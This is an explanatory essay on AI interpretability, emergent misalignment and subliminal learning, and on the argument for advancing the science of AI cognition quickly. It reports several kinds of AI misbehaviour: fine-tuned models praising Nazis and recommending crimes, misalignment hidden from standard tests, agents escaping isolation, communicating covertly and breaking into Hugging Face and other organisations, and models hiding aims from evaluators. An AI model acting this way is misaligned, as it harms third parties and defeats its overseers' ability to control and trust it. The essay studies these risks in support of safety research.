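# The science of AI cognition and the case for advancing it quickly to reduce existential risk

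## What would a science of AI cognition study?

The science of AI cognition is the study of the internal processing by which artificial intelligence systems turn inputs into outputs. Researchers describe this processing by the job each part of it does, and the word "cognition" does not imply that the model is conscious. Most of the work concerns large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Engineers can copy these systems, rerun them and read every number inside them, but nobody can yet explain in detail why a model gives one answer instead of another.

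Interest in AI cognition is partly scientific and partly driven by worry about where AI is heading. Misalignment is a model's pursuit of aims that its developers and users did not intend. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's future. Misalignment can become an existential risk through loss of control, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), the work of more than 100 independent experts, defines as AI systems operating outside anyone's control with no clear path to regaining it. If developers could read a model's processing, they might catch misalignment before it led to loss of control. Researchers disagree about how much that would help and whether it is the best use of limited time.

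### How developers make a language model

A language model is a neural network, a very large calculation arranged in layers of simple units called neurons. Each connection between neurons has a numerical strength, called a weight. Training sets the weights, which then stay the same for every input. Activations are the numbers the network computes for a particular input, so they change with every word.

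Text enters the network as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Nearly all leading models use a design called the transformer, which keeps a long list of activations for each token and revises it layer by layer. Each layer computes two updates and adds them to the list. An attention step brings in information from other tokens, and a block of neurons called a multilayer perceptron (MLP) further processes each token's list separately. After the last layer, the model converts the final token's list into a probability for every possible next token. The software picks one, appends it to the text, and runs the calculation again.

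At the start of training, the weights are random and the predictions are worthless. Developers then feed the network billions or trillions of examples. For each one, an algorithm compares the predicted probabilities with the token that came next, and adjusts the weights slightly to make that token more probable. This stage, called pre-training, takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. It produces a base model, which is good at continuing text but not yet good at acting as an assistant.

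Reinforcement learning comes next. The model produces outputs, a scoring process rewards some and penalises others, and the algorithm adjusts the weights to make the rewarded kind more likely. The scores can reflect human preferences or come from checking answers that have a definite right or wrong, as in mathematics or programming. Developers have also trained models to write out their reasoning, called the chain of thought, before they answer.

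Researchers say that models are grown because no one writes instructions for adding numbers, rhyming or translating French. In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025), Amodei credits the phrase "grown more than they are built" to Chris Olah, with whom he co-founded the AI company Anthropic. A developer picks the network's design, the kind of data and the training algorithm, much as a gardener picks the species, soil and trellis, but the mechanisms inside the finished model take shape without further direction. Emmanuel Ameisen, who studies models at Anthropic, told an O'Reilly podcast in 2025 that the work resembles finding out how a mouse works. Researchers watch which parts become active, then switch a part off and see what stops.

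The comparison with living things understates how much access researchers have to AI models. They can record all of a model's internal activity at once, or rerun the same model a thousand times with one part altered, which no biologist can do with a mouse and its cells. In Harvard's *‘A beautiful puzzle’* (2026), Thomas Fel, who studies AI vision models, prefers the term "glass box" to the usual "black box" because all the numbers are visible and only their meaning is unknown.

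### Three levels of analysis and one sum

The usual starting point for supplying the meaning is a scheme that the neuroscientist David Marr set out in *Vision* (1982) and illustrated with a supermarket cash register.

The top level, which Marr called computational, concerns what the device computes and why. A cash register adds rather than multiplies because of what shoppers expect of a bill: buying nothing costs nothing, the order of the goods makes no difference, paying for two piles separately comes to the same total, and returning an item cancels its price. Together, these four conditions define addition. The middle level, the algorithmic, concerns how the device represents numbers and what procedure it uses to combine them. Thirty-seven can be written as 37, as 100101 in binary, or as XXXVII, and the choice matters because adding is easy in the first two and hard in the third. The bottom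 level, implementation, concerns the physical parts that carry out the procedure. A child who adds from right to left and carries the one may be following the same procedure as the register, with a brain instead of transistors.

Now give a language model the text "36+59=" and take the same three levels in turn.

At the top level, the model predicts text, since that is all pre-training rewarded, and computing a sum is just one of the things that text may call for. *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (Ku, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) recommends starting from the training objective because it is the one part of the system that humans wrote down. The objective can explain errors that would be baffling in a calculator. When researchers asked GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023, to count the letters in a list, it was right 97% of the time if the answer was 30 but 17% of the time if the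 answer was 29, probably because "30" appears more often in ordinary writing.

There is a fairly detailed proposal for the middle level. *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (Kantamneni and Tegmark, 2025) studied three small open models on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99 and found that the models represent a number as a point on a kind of helix, which can be pictured as a ruler and four dials. The ruler tracks the number's size, and the dials turn once every 2, 5, 10 and 100 units. For a number a, the ruler gives one value and each dial of period T gives two, cos(2πa/T) and sin(2πa/T), so nine values describe the number.

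To add two numbers, the models in effect rotate one number's dials by the other's angles. On the ten-unit dial, 36 is at 6 and 59 is at 9. Together they make fifteen tenths of a turn, which leaves the pointer at 5, the last digit of 95. The hundred-unit dial ends at 95. The sum's position on each dial follows from the positions of the two numbers by the standard identity cos(x+y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y and the matching identity for sine. Kantamneni and Tegmark call this the "Clock" algorithm, a name introduced in earlier work on much smaller networks.

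At the bottom level, they traced where GPT-J, one of the models, carries out each step. A few attention units, mostly in layers 9 to 14, copy the two helices to the last token. The MLPs in layers 14 to 18 build the helix for the answer, and those in layers 19 to 27 turn it into a prediction. Twenty of the model's 448 attention units account for about 84% of the units' combined contribution.

The chips that an AI model runs on hardly matter here. *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability* (2024) also counts a software medium as implementation, so neurons and weights play the part that transistors play in Marr's cash register. The boundary between the middle and bottom levels is less clear than in his example. Ku and colleagues class the study of circuits, sets of connected parts that carry out one computation, as implementation, though circuits are also much of the "how".

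The Clock also leaves open questions about how models add. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes two parallel paths in a larger model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, one for the rough size of the answer and one for its exact last digit. These paths loosely resemble the ruler and the ten-unit dial. Other researchers hold that models use a collection of rules of thumb, each in its own neurons, rather than a single algorithm. *Disentangling Mathematical Reasoning in LLMs* (2026) still described a unified understanding of how language models do arithmetic as an open problem.

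Marr's scheme also helps to separate cognition from consciousness. *From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026) sets out a five-level framework for assessing whether AI systems are conscious. The first two levels, behaviour and information processing, match Marr's top two. The other three divide his implementation level into a system's intrinsic causal structure, the functions of a living organism, and the organism's coupling to its environment. Theories of consciousness differ on which of the five matter, but people who disagree about whether consciousness takes a living body or just the right algorithm can still agree about how GPT-J adds.

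### Degrees of understanding

People who argue about whether anyone "understands" AI often mean different things by the word. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) defines understanding a network's decisions as being able to use knowledge of its mechanisms to predict its behaviour, even on arbitrary inputs, or to achieve another practical goal such as controlling it. Understanding in this sense comes in degrees, and it helps to distinguish five.

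1. Describing behaviour. On the 10,000 sums, Llama3.1-8B was right 98.0% of the time, GPT-J 80.5% and Pythia-6.9B 77.2%. These figures record what happened and no more.
2. Predicting behaviour on inputs that nobody has tried. The idea that models do worse when the right answer is a rare piece of text is a prediction of this kind, and it held across a range of models and tasks.
3. Explaining the mechanism, as the Clock account tries to do.
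4. Changing the behaviour precisely, by altering the mechanism and getting the intended effect without side effects.
5. Building the same ability by hand, with no training. Programmers can do this for addition and for chess. Nobody has done it for open-ended conversation.

The fourth degree is a good check on the third, because acting on a false account of a mechanism will usually fail. Kantamneni and Tegmark ran GPT-J on the wrong sum, replaced its activations for one of the numbers with the nine-value helix for the right number, and measured how far the output shifted towards the right answer. The helix scored 7.21 on their scale, compared with 8.34 for the model's full activations and 3.09 for a polynomial with the same number of terms. Deleting the helix hurt addition about as much as deleting all of the number's activations. The model therefore seems to use the helix when it adds. But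 the helix did worse than a generic statistical summary of the same size on integer division, multiplying by 1.5 and solving a simple equation, and they concluded that the model's representation of numbers may have further structure that the helix doesn't capture.

People do not always reach these degrees in order. The letter-counting prediction needed no knowledge of mechanism. In *Intelligence Isn't Ineffable*, an online supplement to the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares observe that your mother can predict you better than the best formal model of a brain can. At the fifth degree, too, a programmer who writes an adding routine has shown that they understand addition but may still have no idea how GPT-J adds.

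### From theories of mind to large-scale training

For decades, many AI researchers tried to work out how people reason, see or understand speech and then program what they had found, rather than leaving the mechanism to training. In *The Bitter Lesson*, Richard Sutton (2019) argued that this approach had repeatedly lost to others. The chess program that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997 relied on massive search rather than human understanding of the game. Twenty years later, search combined with learning from self-play succeeded in Go. Statistical methods had already prevailed in speech recognition, and neural networks displaced hand-designed features in computer vision. Sutton wrote that building in human knowledge always helped at first but held progress back over the long run, while general methods that could use more computing power kept improving.

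Sutton went further and called the contents of minds "tremendously, irredeemably complex". He argued that researchers should stop looking for simple ways to think about them and build in only the methods that can discover such complexity. Around the time of the essay, a group at OpenAI was coming to a similar view from its own experiments. Amodei, a member of the group, told the Council on Foreign Relations that the idea was to give fairly simple algorithms more computation and data, and that at the time this had seemed very unlikely to improve AI at all kinds of cognitive tasks.

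The bitter lesson is a claim about how to build capable systems, and it does not show that nobody can understand them afterwards. Sutton's own first example is a counterexample. Deep Blue, the program that beat Kasparov, won by search on a huge scale, yet Yudkowsky and Soares cite it as an AI whose workings people fully understand, because engineers wrote its code by hand and can inspect any part of it. Learning, much more than scale, made capable systems hard to understand. Yudkowsky and Soares, who want a mature science of minds before anyone builds a superhuman one, accept that ChatGPT in particular may remain unexplained even after decades of study, but they deny that this must be true of intelligence in general.

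### The fields that contribute

Three lines of research now address the problem. Interpretability explains a model's behaviour by examining its internals. Some interpretability research aims to build models simple enough to understand from the start, and some aims to explain single decisions. Mechanistic interpretability, the branch that produced the Clock result, aims to reverse-engineer the computations a network has learned, including the representations they use.

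Learning theory starts instead from the training procedure and studies mathematically what it will produce. The letter-counting prediction draws partly on this approach, since the effect of rare answers was derived from a probabilistic analysis of next-token prediction.

The third line of research borrows its experiments from psychology. *Machine Psychology* (Hagendorff, Dasgupta and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes this approach from benchmark testing, which mostly measures how well a model scores. A psychological experiment starts from a hypothesis about how a model should respond if it has a certain ability or internal representation, and how it should respond if it doesn't. Much of the work is in designing controls that rule out other explanations for the response. Failures are also hard to interpret, because a model may have an ability and still make mistakes, just as people who know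 how to add sometimes get a sum wrong. The method suits very large models, and it works on commercial ones whose weights outsiders cannot see. Its results can become outdated quickly. Many human-like reasoning biases found in earlier language models had largely disappeared from the models current in 2024, either because the newer models reasoned better or because the classic test questions had leaked into their training data.

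Asking a model how it works is the easiest experiment to run, but a poor one. When Anthropic's researchers asked Claude 3.5 Haiku how it had added 36 and 59, it described carrying the one, as taught in schools, although the researchers had found that it used two parallel paths. The model presumably learned its explanation from text in which people explain sums, and learned its way of adding from having to get sums right. Further questioning, however extensive, might not have revealed the mismatch, which is one reason *The Personality Illusion* (2025) calls for combining behavioural experiments and interpretability on the same models.

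## In what sense are advanced AI systems not understood?

The developer of a language model knows its design, its training procedure and every weight. Outsiders often know less because developers keep some of this information secret. For example, *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) had to use an outside estimate of the number of weights in OpenAI's GPT-4o, a figure OpenAI already has.

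OpenAI could not look up which of the network's learned procedures produce a given behaviour, or what the model will do in untested conditions. Running the model shows what it does on one input at a time, and no one can test every input. Asking the model is unreliable, because models often describe their own reasoning inaccurately. *An Alien Mind*, an essay on these systems by OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki (2026), opens under the heading "Intellect we don't fully understand".

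### Why falling loss does not foretell abilities

Developers can predict a model's loss rather well. Loss measures how badly the model predicts text, and a perfect predictor would score zero. To calculate it, developers take text that the model did not see in training and average −log p over all the tokens, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next.

In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), Jared Kaplan and colleagues showed that loss falls along a smooth curve as developers add computation, data or weights. For computation C, the loss is L = (C₀/C)^α, where C₀ is a constant and α was about 0.05, so ten times the computation cut the loss by about 11%. Developers can therefore use small training runs to predict roughly what loss a much larger run will reach. The curve applies to a fixed training recipe, and better recipes shift it. OpenAI's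 *Perplexity and Intelligence*, published in November 2026, reports a steep extra fall in loss that year and attributes it mostly to long-term research and investment in computing.

The same post shows that a model's loss is a poor guide to what it can do. GPT-3.5, with a loss of about 0.99 on OpenAI's own code, could hold a fluent conversation. GPT-4, at about 0.91, could reason usefully step by step, and a model at about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking mathematics. If the losses use natural logarithms, as is usual, the typical (geometric mean) probability given to the right token rose from 37% to 40% and then to 47%. The rise from 40% to 47% gives no reason to expect research mathematics. OpenAI acknowledges that nobody could predict which abilities would appear at which loss. It expects more abilities to appear between 0.68 and 0.70 but does not know which.

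It is hard to tell from a model's loss which abilities it has, partly because loss is an average over every kind of text, and any one ability matters for only a few tokens. Suppose that one token in 100,000 is the last digit of a sum. A model that guesses among the ten digits has a loss of log 10, or about 2.3, on that token, and a model that can add has a loss near zero. Learning to add would then lower the average by about 0.00002, which nobody would notice among thousands of other small improvements. Many different mixtures of abilities can also produce the same average loss.

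Later stages of training further weaken the link between pre-training loss and capability. The blogger thezvi noted in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 have nearly the same pre-training loss, although GPT-5.2 came almost three years later and is far more capable. Most of OpenAI's progress between the two came from these later stages and from models that reason before they answer.

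Loss is an even poorer guide to a model's motives. A base model lowers its loss by predicting text well, whether a kind or a cruel person wrote it. Developers therefore can't tell from the loss whether the finished assistant will resemble the kind writers or the cruel ones in a situation they never tested.

### Emergent misalignment

Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model on a smaller, more specific set of examples. In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests, each answered with code that contained a security flaw. The requests did not ask for flawed code, and the answers did not mention the flaws. When the model was then asked about topics unrelated to programming, it praised Nazis, recommended crimes and gave dangerous medical advice. The researchers called this effect emergent misalignment.

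The rate depended heavily on the questions. As Schreiber and Goldstein point out, the model gave misaligned answers 20% of the time on eight questions that Betley's group had picked because they showed interesting behaviour, and 6% of the time on 48 questions fixed in advance. A control experiment made the result more puzzling. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) describes how the same flawed code mostly failed to produce the effect when it was presented as material for a security course. So the code alone could not be responsible, and what the examples implied about the person writing it seemed to matter.

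Other kinds of bad training had similar results. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI fine-tuned GPT-4o on wrong advice about health, law, car maintenance and other subjects (*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, 2025). After training on bad car advice, the model answered a request for quick ways to make money by suggesting a bank robbery. Subtly wrong advice did slightly more damage than absurdly wrong advice. Reinforcement learning also produced the effect, even though the model received only a score for each answer and had no examples of bad behaviour to copy.

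Schreiber and Goldstein tested how general the effect is by repeating the insecure-code training on GPT-4o and on 12 open models, whose weights anyone can download. They had the models finish sentences such as "If someone betrayed me after I trusted them, I would". One large model wrote that it would end the friendship if it had trained on secure code, but wrote a threat at gunpoint if it had trained on insecure code. The original finding held for GPT-4o, but only two of the 12 open models, each with more than 200 billion weights, became misaligned in both of two training runs. Misalignment also appeared late in training, and in five of the seven affected runs, stopping early would have avoided it while keeping at least 90% of the coding skill the training was meant to teach.

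That is reassuring only if the tests can detect misalignment, and Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) found in *Conditional misalignment* that the usual ones can miss it. They trained GPT-4o on a mixture of 90% insecure code and 10% ordinary helpful conversation. The model gave misaligned answers to the standard questions less than 0.4% of the time, but the rate was 25% when they told it to format its answers as Python code, which resembled the training data. Wang and colleagues had reported that about 200 good examples fully suppressed the misalignment caused by insecure code. Dubiński and colleagues used up to 10,000 and could still bring it out with prompts that hinted at code. A model trained on the security-course control data also became misaligned when the prompt mentioned educational purposes.

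One of the two main explanations is that the model already contains something like a bad character, learned from the text in pre-training, and that the narrow training brings it out. Wang and colleagues looked for this character with a sparse autoencoder, a second network trained to rewrite activations as a combination of a few features, each standing for one property. They found a "toxic persona" feature. Adding it to GPT-4o's activations made the model misaligned, and subtracting it from misaligned models made them behave better. Nadaf found a related set of activation patterns in a 14-billion-weight model before any bad training. Blocking those patterns throughout fine-tuning cut misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero, while blocking a random set of the same size made no difference.

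In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) reject the bad-character account and argue that the effect is ordinary generalisation, in which training changes a model's answers most on prompts that it already represents similarly to the training examples. Before the harmful training, they measured how far the activations for each of 822 test prompts lay from the average for the training data. After training, prompts closer to that average tended to get more misaligned answers, with an average rank correlation between distance and misalignment of −0.73 across 12 combinations of model and data. Models that were only told to act evil showed no such pattern. The bad-character account also implies that a fix for one misaligned model should help another. But when they took the activation pattern linked to misalignment in a model trained on insecure code and removed it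 from a model trained on bad medical advice, the second model became more misaligned.

These results are hard to reconcile because they come from different models, training data and methods. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, November 2026) therefore concludes that nobody has yet tested the explanations against one another, and that it is still unknown why the effects of narrow training spread so widely.

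Behaviour learned in training can also spread in unexpected ways in a company's own research systems. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), in July 2026 AI agents being tested for cybersecurity skills escaped their isolated environment, coordinated through unauthorised channels, and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI believes that the unauthorised communication grew out of training in which agents were supposed to work together. An internal team had seen early signs in May, but the leaders who handled the first security response in July did not know how much the agents were communicating.

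### Subliminal learning

In emergent misalignment, the training data contained something bad. Alex Cloud and colleagues reported in 2025 that a model can also pick up a trait from data in which people can find no sign of it, an effect they called subliminal learning. They instructed one model, the teacher, to love owls and had it write sequences of numbers. They then removed any reference to the trait from the output and fine-tuned a second copy of the same model, the student, on what was left. The student named owls as its favourite animal more often than before. The effect occurs mainly when teacher and student start out as the same model, which suggests that the numbers carry traces of that particular network rather than a hidden message about owls that any reader could decode.

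The effect can be large, but it depends on how the model is trained and tested. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, trained a small open student model on 10,000 number sequences from a teacher model that favoured wolves. In one set-up, the share of the student's answers that mentioned wolves rose from 8.9% to 50.4%. When they tested the same student without the model's standard opening instructions, the share was only 12.9%. The effect disappeared when they trained all of the model's weights, and appeared only with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a method that uses fewer computing resources, leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small addition to them.

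Nief and colleagues therefore consider subliminal learning a fragile by-product of one training method. That may be right for small open models, but Cloud's group also reliably found the effect in GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 using OpenAI's fine-tuning service. Nief and colleagues note that OpenAI does not publish the details of how that service trains a model.

*Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (Blank, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) gives the most complete explanation so far of how a student model can acquire a teacher model's preference by training on numbers the teacher wrote. An instruction to love owls shifts the teacher's activations in a particular direction. That shift slightly changes which numbers the teacher writes, and a student that learns to imitate them acquires much the same shift, which makes it favour owls when someone later asks it about animals. The numbers do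 not pass the preference on to a different model, because that model represents owls by a different direction.

The explanation makes testable predictions. Blank and colleagues added the shift for each of 16 animals directly to an untrained model and checked whether its preferences changed. The shifts for raccoons, rabbits, giraffes and frogs had no effect, and students did not learn to like those animals from numbers either. Peacocks were an exception at first. The shift worked, but the student did not pick up the preference after two passes through the data, though it did after ten.

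Predicting exactly what the student will learn is harder. Zhao and Zhong (2026), in *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning*, measured how each teacher's numbers affected a student's liking for 30 colours, animals or cities. In 75.3% of 900 cases, some other option gained more than the one the teacher preferred. For instance, a teacher that loved emerald could raise the student's preference for green more than for emerald. Zhao and Zhong also tested a version of the shift that Blank and colleagues describe. Its predictions correlated with the full pattern of gains at between 0.35 and 0.81, depending on the traits and the training method. Other explanations are still possible, and *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* (2026) lists several, including chance links between particular numbers and particular animals.

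### Are neural networks white boxes?

Some researchers object to the idea that AI systems are mysterious. In *AI Is Easy to Control* (2023), Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope argued that neural networks are "white boxes", because anyone who has the weights can read and change every number inside. Training uses this access at every step. Nobody has such access to a human brain, yet parents and schools still influence how children turn out.

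Belrose and Pope are right about access, which is also the point behind Fel's "glass box", and the research on emergent misalignment and subliminal learning depends on it. But access is different from an explanation, which is an account short enough for a person to use and good enough to predict what will happen in a case no one has run. OpenAI had every weight of GPT-4o, yet Betley's group discovered emergent misalignment from outside the company and, according to Li and colleagues, by accident. The training algorithm could also change every weight. It moved the weights in whatever directions made insecure code more likely, and no one knew that some of those directions also led the model to praise Nazis.

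Being able to change every number in a model also helps little without knowing which ones to change. Nadaf tried three ways of editing a misaligned model's weights after training, and none removed the misaligned tendency. In the most precise attempt, most of the pattern reappeared in the same part of the model that the edit had cleared.

Belrose and Pope could answer that control does not require an explanation. A developer can train a model, test it and retrain it until it behaves. This often works, as early stopping does for emergent misalignment, but it only corrects failures that the tests reveal. The model that answered standard questions well but behaved badly when asked for Python formatting would have passed many tests. Access may yet lead to explanation sooner than most people expect. Nick Cammarata, a longtime interpretability researcher, now argues that networks are far more readable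 than the field had assumed.

People also disagree about whether building AI teaches anyone about minds. Nate Soares wrote in 2023 that modern AI engineering is about training enormous networks on enormous amounts of data, not about comprehending minds. Commenters replied that training models is one of the best ways ever devised to study minds, because researchers had little to test theories of machine intelligence against before there were working systems. One commenter compared AI developers with the Wright brothers, who found the published data on wings unreliable, built a wind tunnel and tested more than 200 wing shapes before they had a powered aeroplane.

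The comparison is a good one, and emergent misalignment supports it, because the discovery came from a training run rather than from theory. But the reply leaves out that the Wrights' tests gave them figures they could use to design a better wing, while training a model for sale mostly produces the model and its scores. To learn why the model behaves as it does, someone has to train further models that differ in one respect, as Betley's group did with the security-course examples. That is separate work, and a company can sell a model without doing it.

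### How far current understanding goes

How well researchers understand these systems depends on what they are trying to do. Even describing behaviour is difficult. Domingues and colleagues scored eight open models on eight kinds of bad behaviour, such as deception and discrimination, after training on 13 datasets. They report that the measured rate of emergent misalignment changes when a different AI model grades the same answers, and that models with the same overall rate often misbehaved in quite different ways.

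Researchers can predict a model's loss well but its abilities poorly. The −0.73 correlation that Li and colleagues found for emergent misalignment is strong for this field, but they calculated it from averages over groups of up to 20 prompts, so any single answer is harder to predict. Their method also came more than a year after researchers discovered emergent misalignment. It helps predict where a known effect will appear, which is easier than predicting that a new effect will exist.

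Researchers have mechanistic explanations for some narrow tasks, such as the "Clock" account of how small models add, and perhaps now for subliminal learning. They also have several explanations for emergent misalignment, but these cannot all be right. Precise control is further off. When Nadaf blocked the activation patterns, misalignment fell to zero, but the model also failed to learn the narrow behaviour that the fine-tuning was teaching. That behaviour was giving bad advice, so losing it did no harm, but the method would not have worked for a developer who wanted to keep what the model had learned and remove only the side effect.

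## Why do some researchers say this science must advance quickly?

Companies already sell models that nobody understands well, and so far people have been able to recover when those models fail. Some researchers think that this will stop being true as AI becomes more powerful. They differ on many points, but most of them rely on some version of this argument:

1. AI systems are gaining abilities faster than people are learning how the systems work.
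2. Training can give a system aims that its developers did not intend.
3. Testing a system's behaviour cannot rule out such aims, because the system may behave well during tests and differently once it has real power.
4. Some failures of a very powerful system would be permanent.
5. People therefore need to understand such systems before building them or giving them power.

Researchers can collect evidence on whether understanding is lagging and whether training produces unintended aims. Whether a failure would be permanent is a matter of judgement, because it depends on systems that do not exist yet. The claim about testing is partly empirical, since people can check whether models recognise tests, but it also requires a judgement about how a model would use power it has never had. The conclusion that this science must advance quickly is also a judgement, because it assumes that understanding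 would prevent the worst failures and that nothing easier would. Other safety researchers dispute this.

### The evidence behind the argument

Understanding of AI is clearly behind its capabilities. Eric Horvitz, Microsoft's chief scientific officer, wrote in *A Moment in Time for AI* (2024) that neural networks' capabilities were emerging faster than people's understanding of the principles behind them. By September 2026, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*, an unreleased OpenAI model had solved one of the seven Millennium Prize problems, which are among the most famous in mathematics. Amodei reported in 2025 that Anthropic had found over 30 million features in one medium-sized model, but said even a small model might contain a billion or more concepts. On those figures, Anthropic had found at most about 3% of the medium-sized model's concepts.

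The gap's rate of growth is harder to estimate because no common unit measures both abilities and understanding. Understanding has improved quickly too. Amodei wrote that only a year before his essay, nobody could trace a model's thoughts or identify millions of concepts inside it. The order of events matters more for safety than the relative speeds, because a science that lagged for years would still be good enough if it matured before AI became dangerous. Researchers can only forecast whether it will.

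The evidence that training can produce unintended aims has strengthened. Emergent misalignment was an unforeseen effect of training, but it involved models giving bad answers, which is different from pursuing a goal. In April 2025, Amodei wrote that nobody had seen a model develop a general intent to deceive people to gain power. Models had lied in experiments, but mostly after somewhat artificial training.

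The break-in at Hugging Face followed in July 2026. Days later, Anthropic disclosed that a configuration error had given three versions of Claude internet access during cybersecurity tests, and that they had broken into the systems of three organisations, according to Nairametrics' *Anthropic researcher quits, warns AI labs are ‘gambling with our lives’* (2026). Exame's *Cientista-chefe da OpenAI pede ‘cautela extrema’ com avanço acelerado da IA* (2026) reports that the OpenAI agents had learned to hold back from manipulating people, but did not apply the same caution to other actions outside their task, and wrote to several sites on the open internet.

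People still disagree about what happened at Hugging Face. The newsletter Contraptions describes one camp that sees the beginnings of a machine civilisation and another that sees an ordinary security failure, with badly isolated software, exposed passwords and too many permissions. Both could be partly right. The agents seem to have been trying to do well on a test, as their developers wanted, but they used methods the developers did not want. That is a failure of training, though it is weaker evidence for a secret, long-term aim.

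Amodei says testing might miss such an aim, and compares testing to asking someone whether they are a terrorist. The answer may tell you something, but nobody would rely on it. Suppose that one model in ten has a hidden aim, and that a test catches half of these models and passes all the harmless ones. About 5% of the models that pass will then have a hidden aim, down from 10% before the test. But if models with hidden aims always recognise the test and behave well, the share stays at 10%, and more tests of the same kind won't lower it.

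Models sometimes recognise when they are being tested, which researchers call evaluation awareness. Tests can also fail without any deception. The standard questions missed the problem in the model that misbehaved when asked for Python formatting, but a better test would have found it. Imperfect testing alone therefore does not show that people need to look inside models. The need is greatest if a model can generally tell tests from real use, or if it would change its behaviour only after gaining a kind of power that no tester can safely give it.

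The most contested step is the claim that some failures would be permanent. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, puts the chance that AI kills everyone within the next decade at more than 10%. TheWrap also quotes him as saying that the risk from present models is low. He worries about superintelligence, AI far more capable than people, arising from recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better ones with less and less human help.

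The entrepreneur Jerry Kaplan, who lectures at Stanford, thinks this fear comes mainly from science fiction. In Mounk's interview *Jerry Kaplan on Why AI Won’t Kill Us All*, he would not rule out extinction by AI but compared the risk to that of hostile aliens landing tomorrow. He considers biological warfare, and possibly nuclear war, a real existential risk.

Nobody can estimate the probability of an existential catastrophe from AI by counting past cases, because there are none. The argument does not need a figure as high as Hubinger's, since even a small chance of such a catastrophe would justify a good deal of research. It would be a much weaker reason for measures that require larger sacrifices, such as halting AI development.

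### Amodei's race

In *The Urgency of Interpretability*, Amodei describes a race between interpretability and model intelligence. He writes that AI equivalent to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" could arrive as soon as 2026 or 2027. He would bet strongly that interpretability will become a reliable way to diagnose problems in even very advanced AI within five to ten years, or between 2030 and 2035. On those dates, the powerful systems would arrive three to nine years before reliable diagnosis. Amodei considers it "basically unacceptable" for humanity to be totally ignorant of how such systems work.

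Anthropic therefore set a goal of using interpretability to reliably detect most problems in models by 2027, about three years before the earliest date in Amodei's bet. He envisions something like a medical scan that would look for tendencies to lie or seek power, and for weaknesses that let users bypass a model's safeguards. Developers would scan a model, train it further to correct any problems they found, and scan it again.

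The scan is useful only if it stays independent of the training. Developers test a model's abilities on questions kept out of its training data, because a model trained on the answers will score well whether or not it has the ability. Amodei wants to use interpretability as the same kind of independent test for alignment. If developers trained a model directly to produce a healthy-looking scan, the scan might look healthy even when the model wasn't. Scanning a model many times and adjusting the training after each scan also makes the scan less reliable, but more slowly. He therefore recommends treating the scan of an important model like a secret exam and not using it too often.

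Amodei also expects the science to help settle the debate about risk. Because nobody can catch a model thinking deceitful thoughts, people have to rely on theoretical arguments, which some find compelling and others find laughable. Amodei sympathises with both reactions. At the time, he was very doubtful that companies could slow down. He thought compelling evidence of danger might just make it possible, and that interpretability was the most likely source of that evidence.

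He therefore wants more researchers in companies and universities to work on interpretability. He especially encourages neuroscientists, since data are much easier to collect from artificial networks than from brains. He wants governments to make companies disclose their safety practices, including how they use interpretability, but not to require scans yet, because nobody knows what such a law should require. He also supports restrictions on selling advanced chips to China. These might give democracies a lead of one or two years, and they could use part of that time to get interpretability ready.

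By Amodei's own dates, though, the gap is at least three years, so a two-year lead would not cover it. The plan works only if the research also goes faster than he was willing to bet. Amodei would reply that the race is not all or nothing, because every advance in interpretability improves the odds. That makes his argument easier to defend than the claim that nobody should build powerful AI without a complete science of how it thinks.

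### Horvitz and West's narrowing window

Amodei's main worry is that there is too little time to understand AI. Horvitz and Robert West, a researcher at the Swiss university EPFL, add that AI may become harder to understand over time. They made this argument in *A narrowing window to understand AI*, which the journal Science published in June 2026.

TechRadar's *Microsoft CSO acknowledges that humans are struggling to keep up with AI* reports that some researchers are concerned about AI systems that design and refine other AI systems. If AI systems choose the design and training method, people could know even less about a network than they do today. This shift has started but is far from complete. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI stated in September 2026 that people still set its research priorities. It also stated that more than half of the successful tasks its agents worked on for four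 to eight hours had needed a person to step in at least once.

Horvitz and West also worry that AI systems working together may come to communicate in ways that suit them better than ordinary language but that people cannot follow. According to Tech Edition's *Microsoft warns that understanding of AI may be slipping*, they use the term "interactional opacity" for cases where systems coordinate successfully but an observer cannot tell how their exchanges lead to a decision. Horvitz and West want researchers to study such systems closely. Explaining each model separately might not explain what the models decide together. At Hugging Face, the agents left more than 70,000 messages and files, Contraptions reports. Much of what they wrote was readable, but there was too much for the human investigators to work through.

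At the same time, AI systems are getting better at understanding people. They can model human fear, uncertainty and the need to belong, even as people may understand AI less and less. This matters for testing because a system that can predict what people hope to see can more easily show it to them.

If Horvitz and West are right, waiting has a downside, because research that is possible on today's models may not be possible on their successors. But more capable AI can also make the research easier. Anthropic already uses AI systems to work out what the features in its models mean, which would be impractical to do by hand for 30 million features. So opportunities for this research could keep shrinking, but it is not obvious that they will.

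### Coxon's question and Berg's answer

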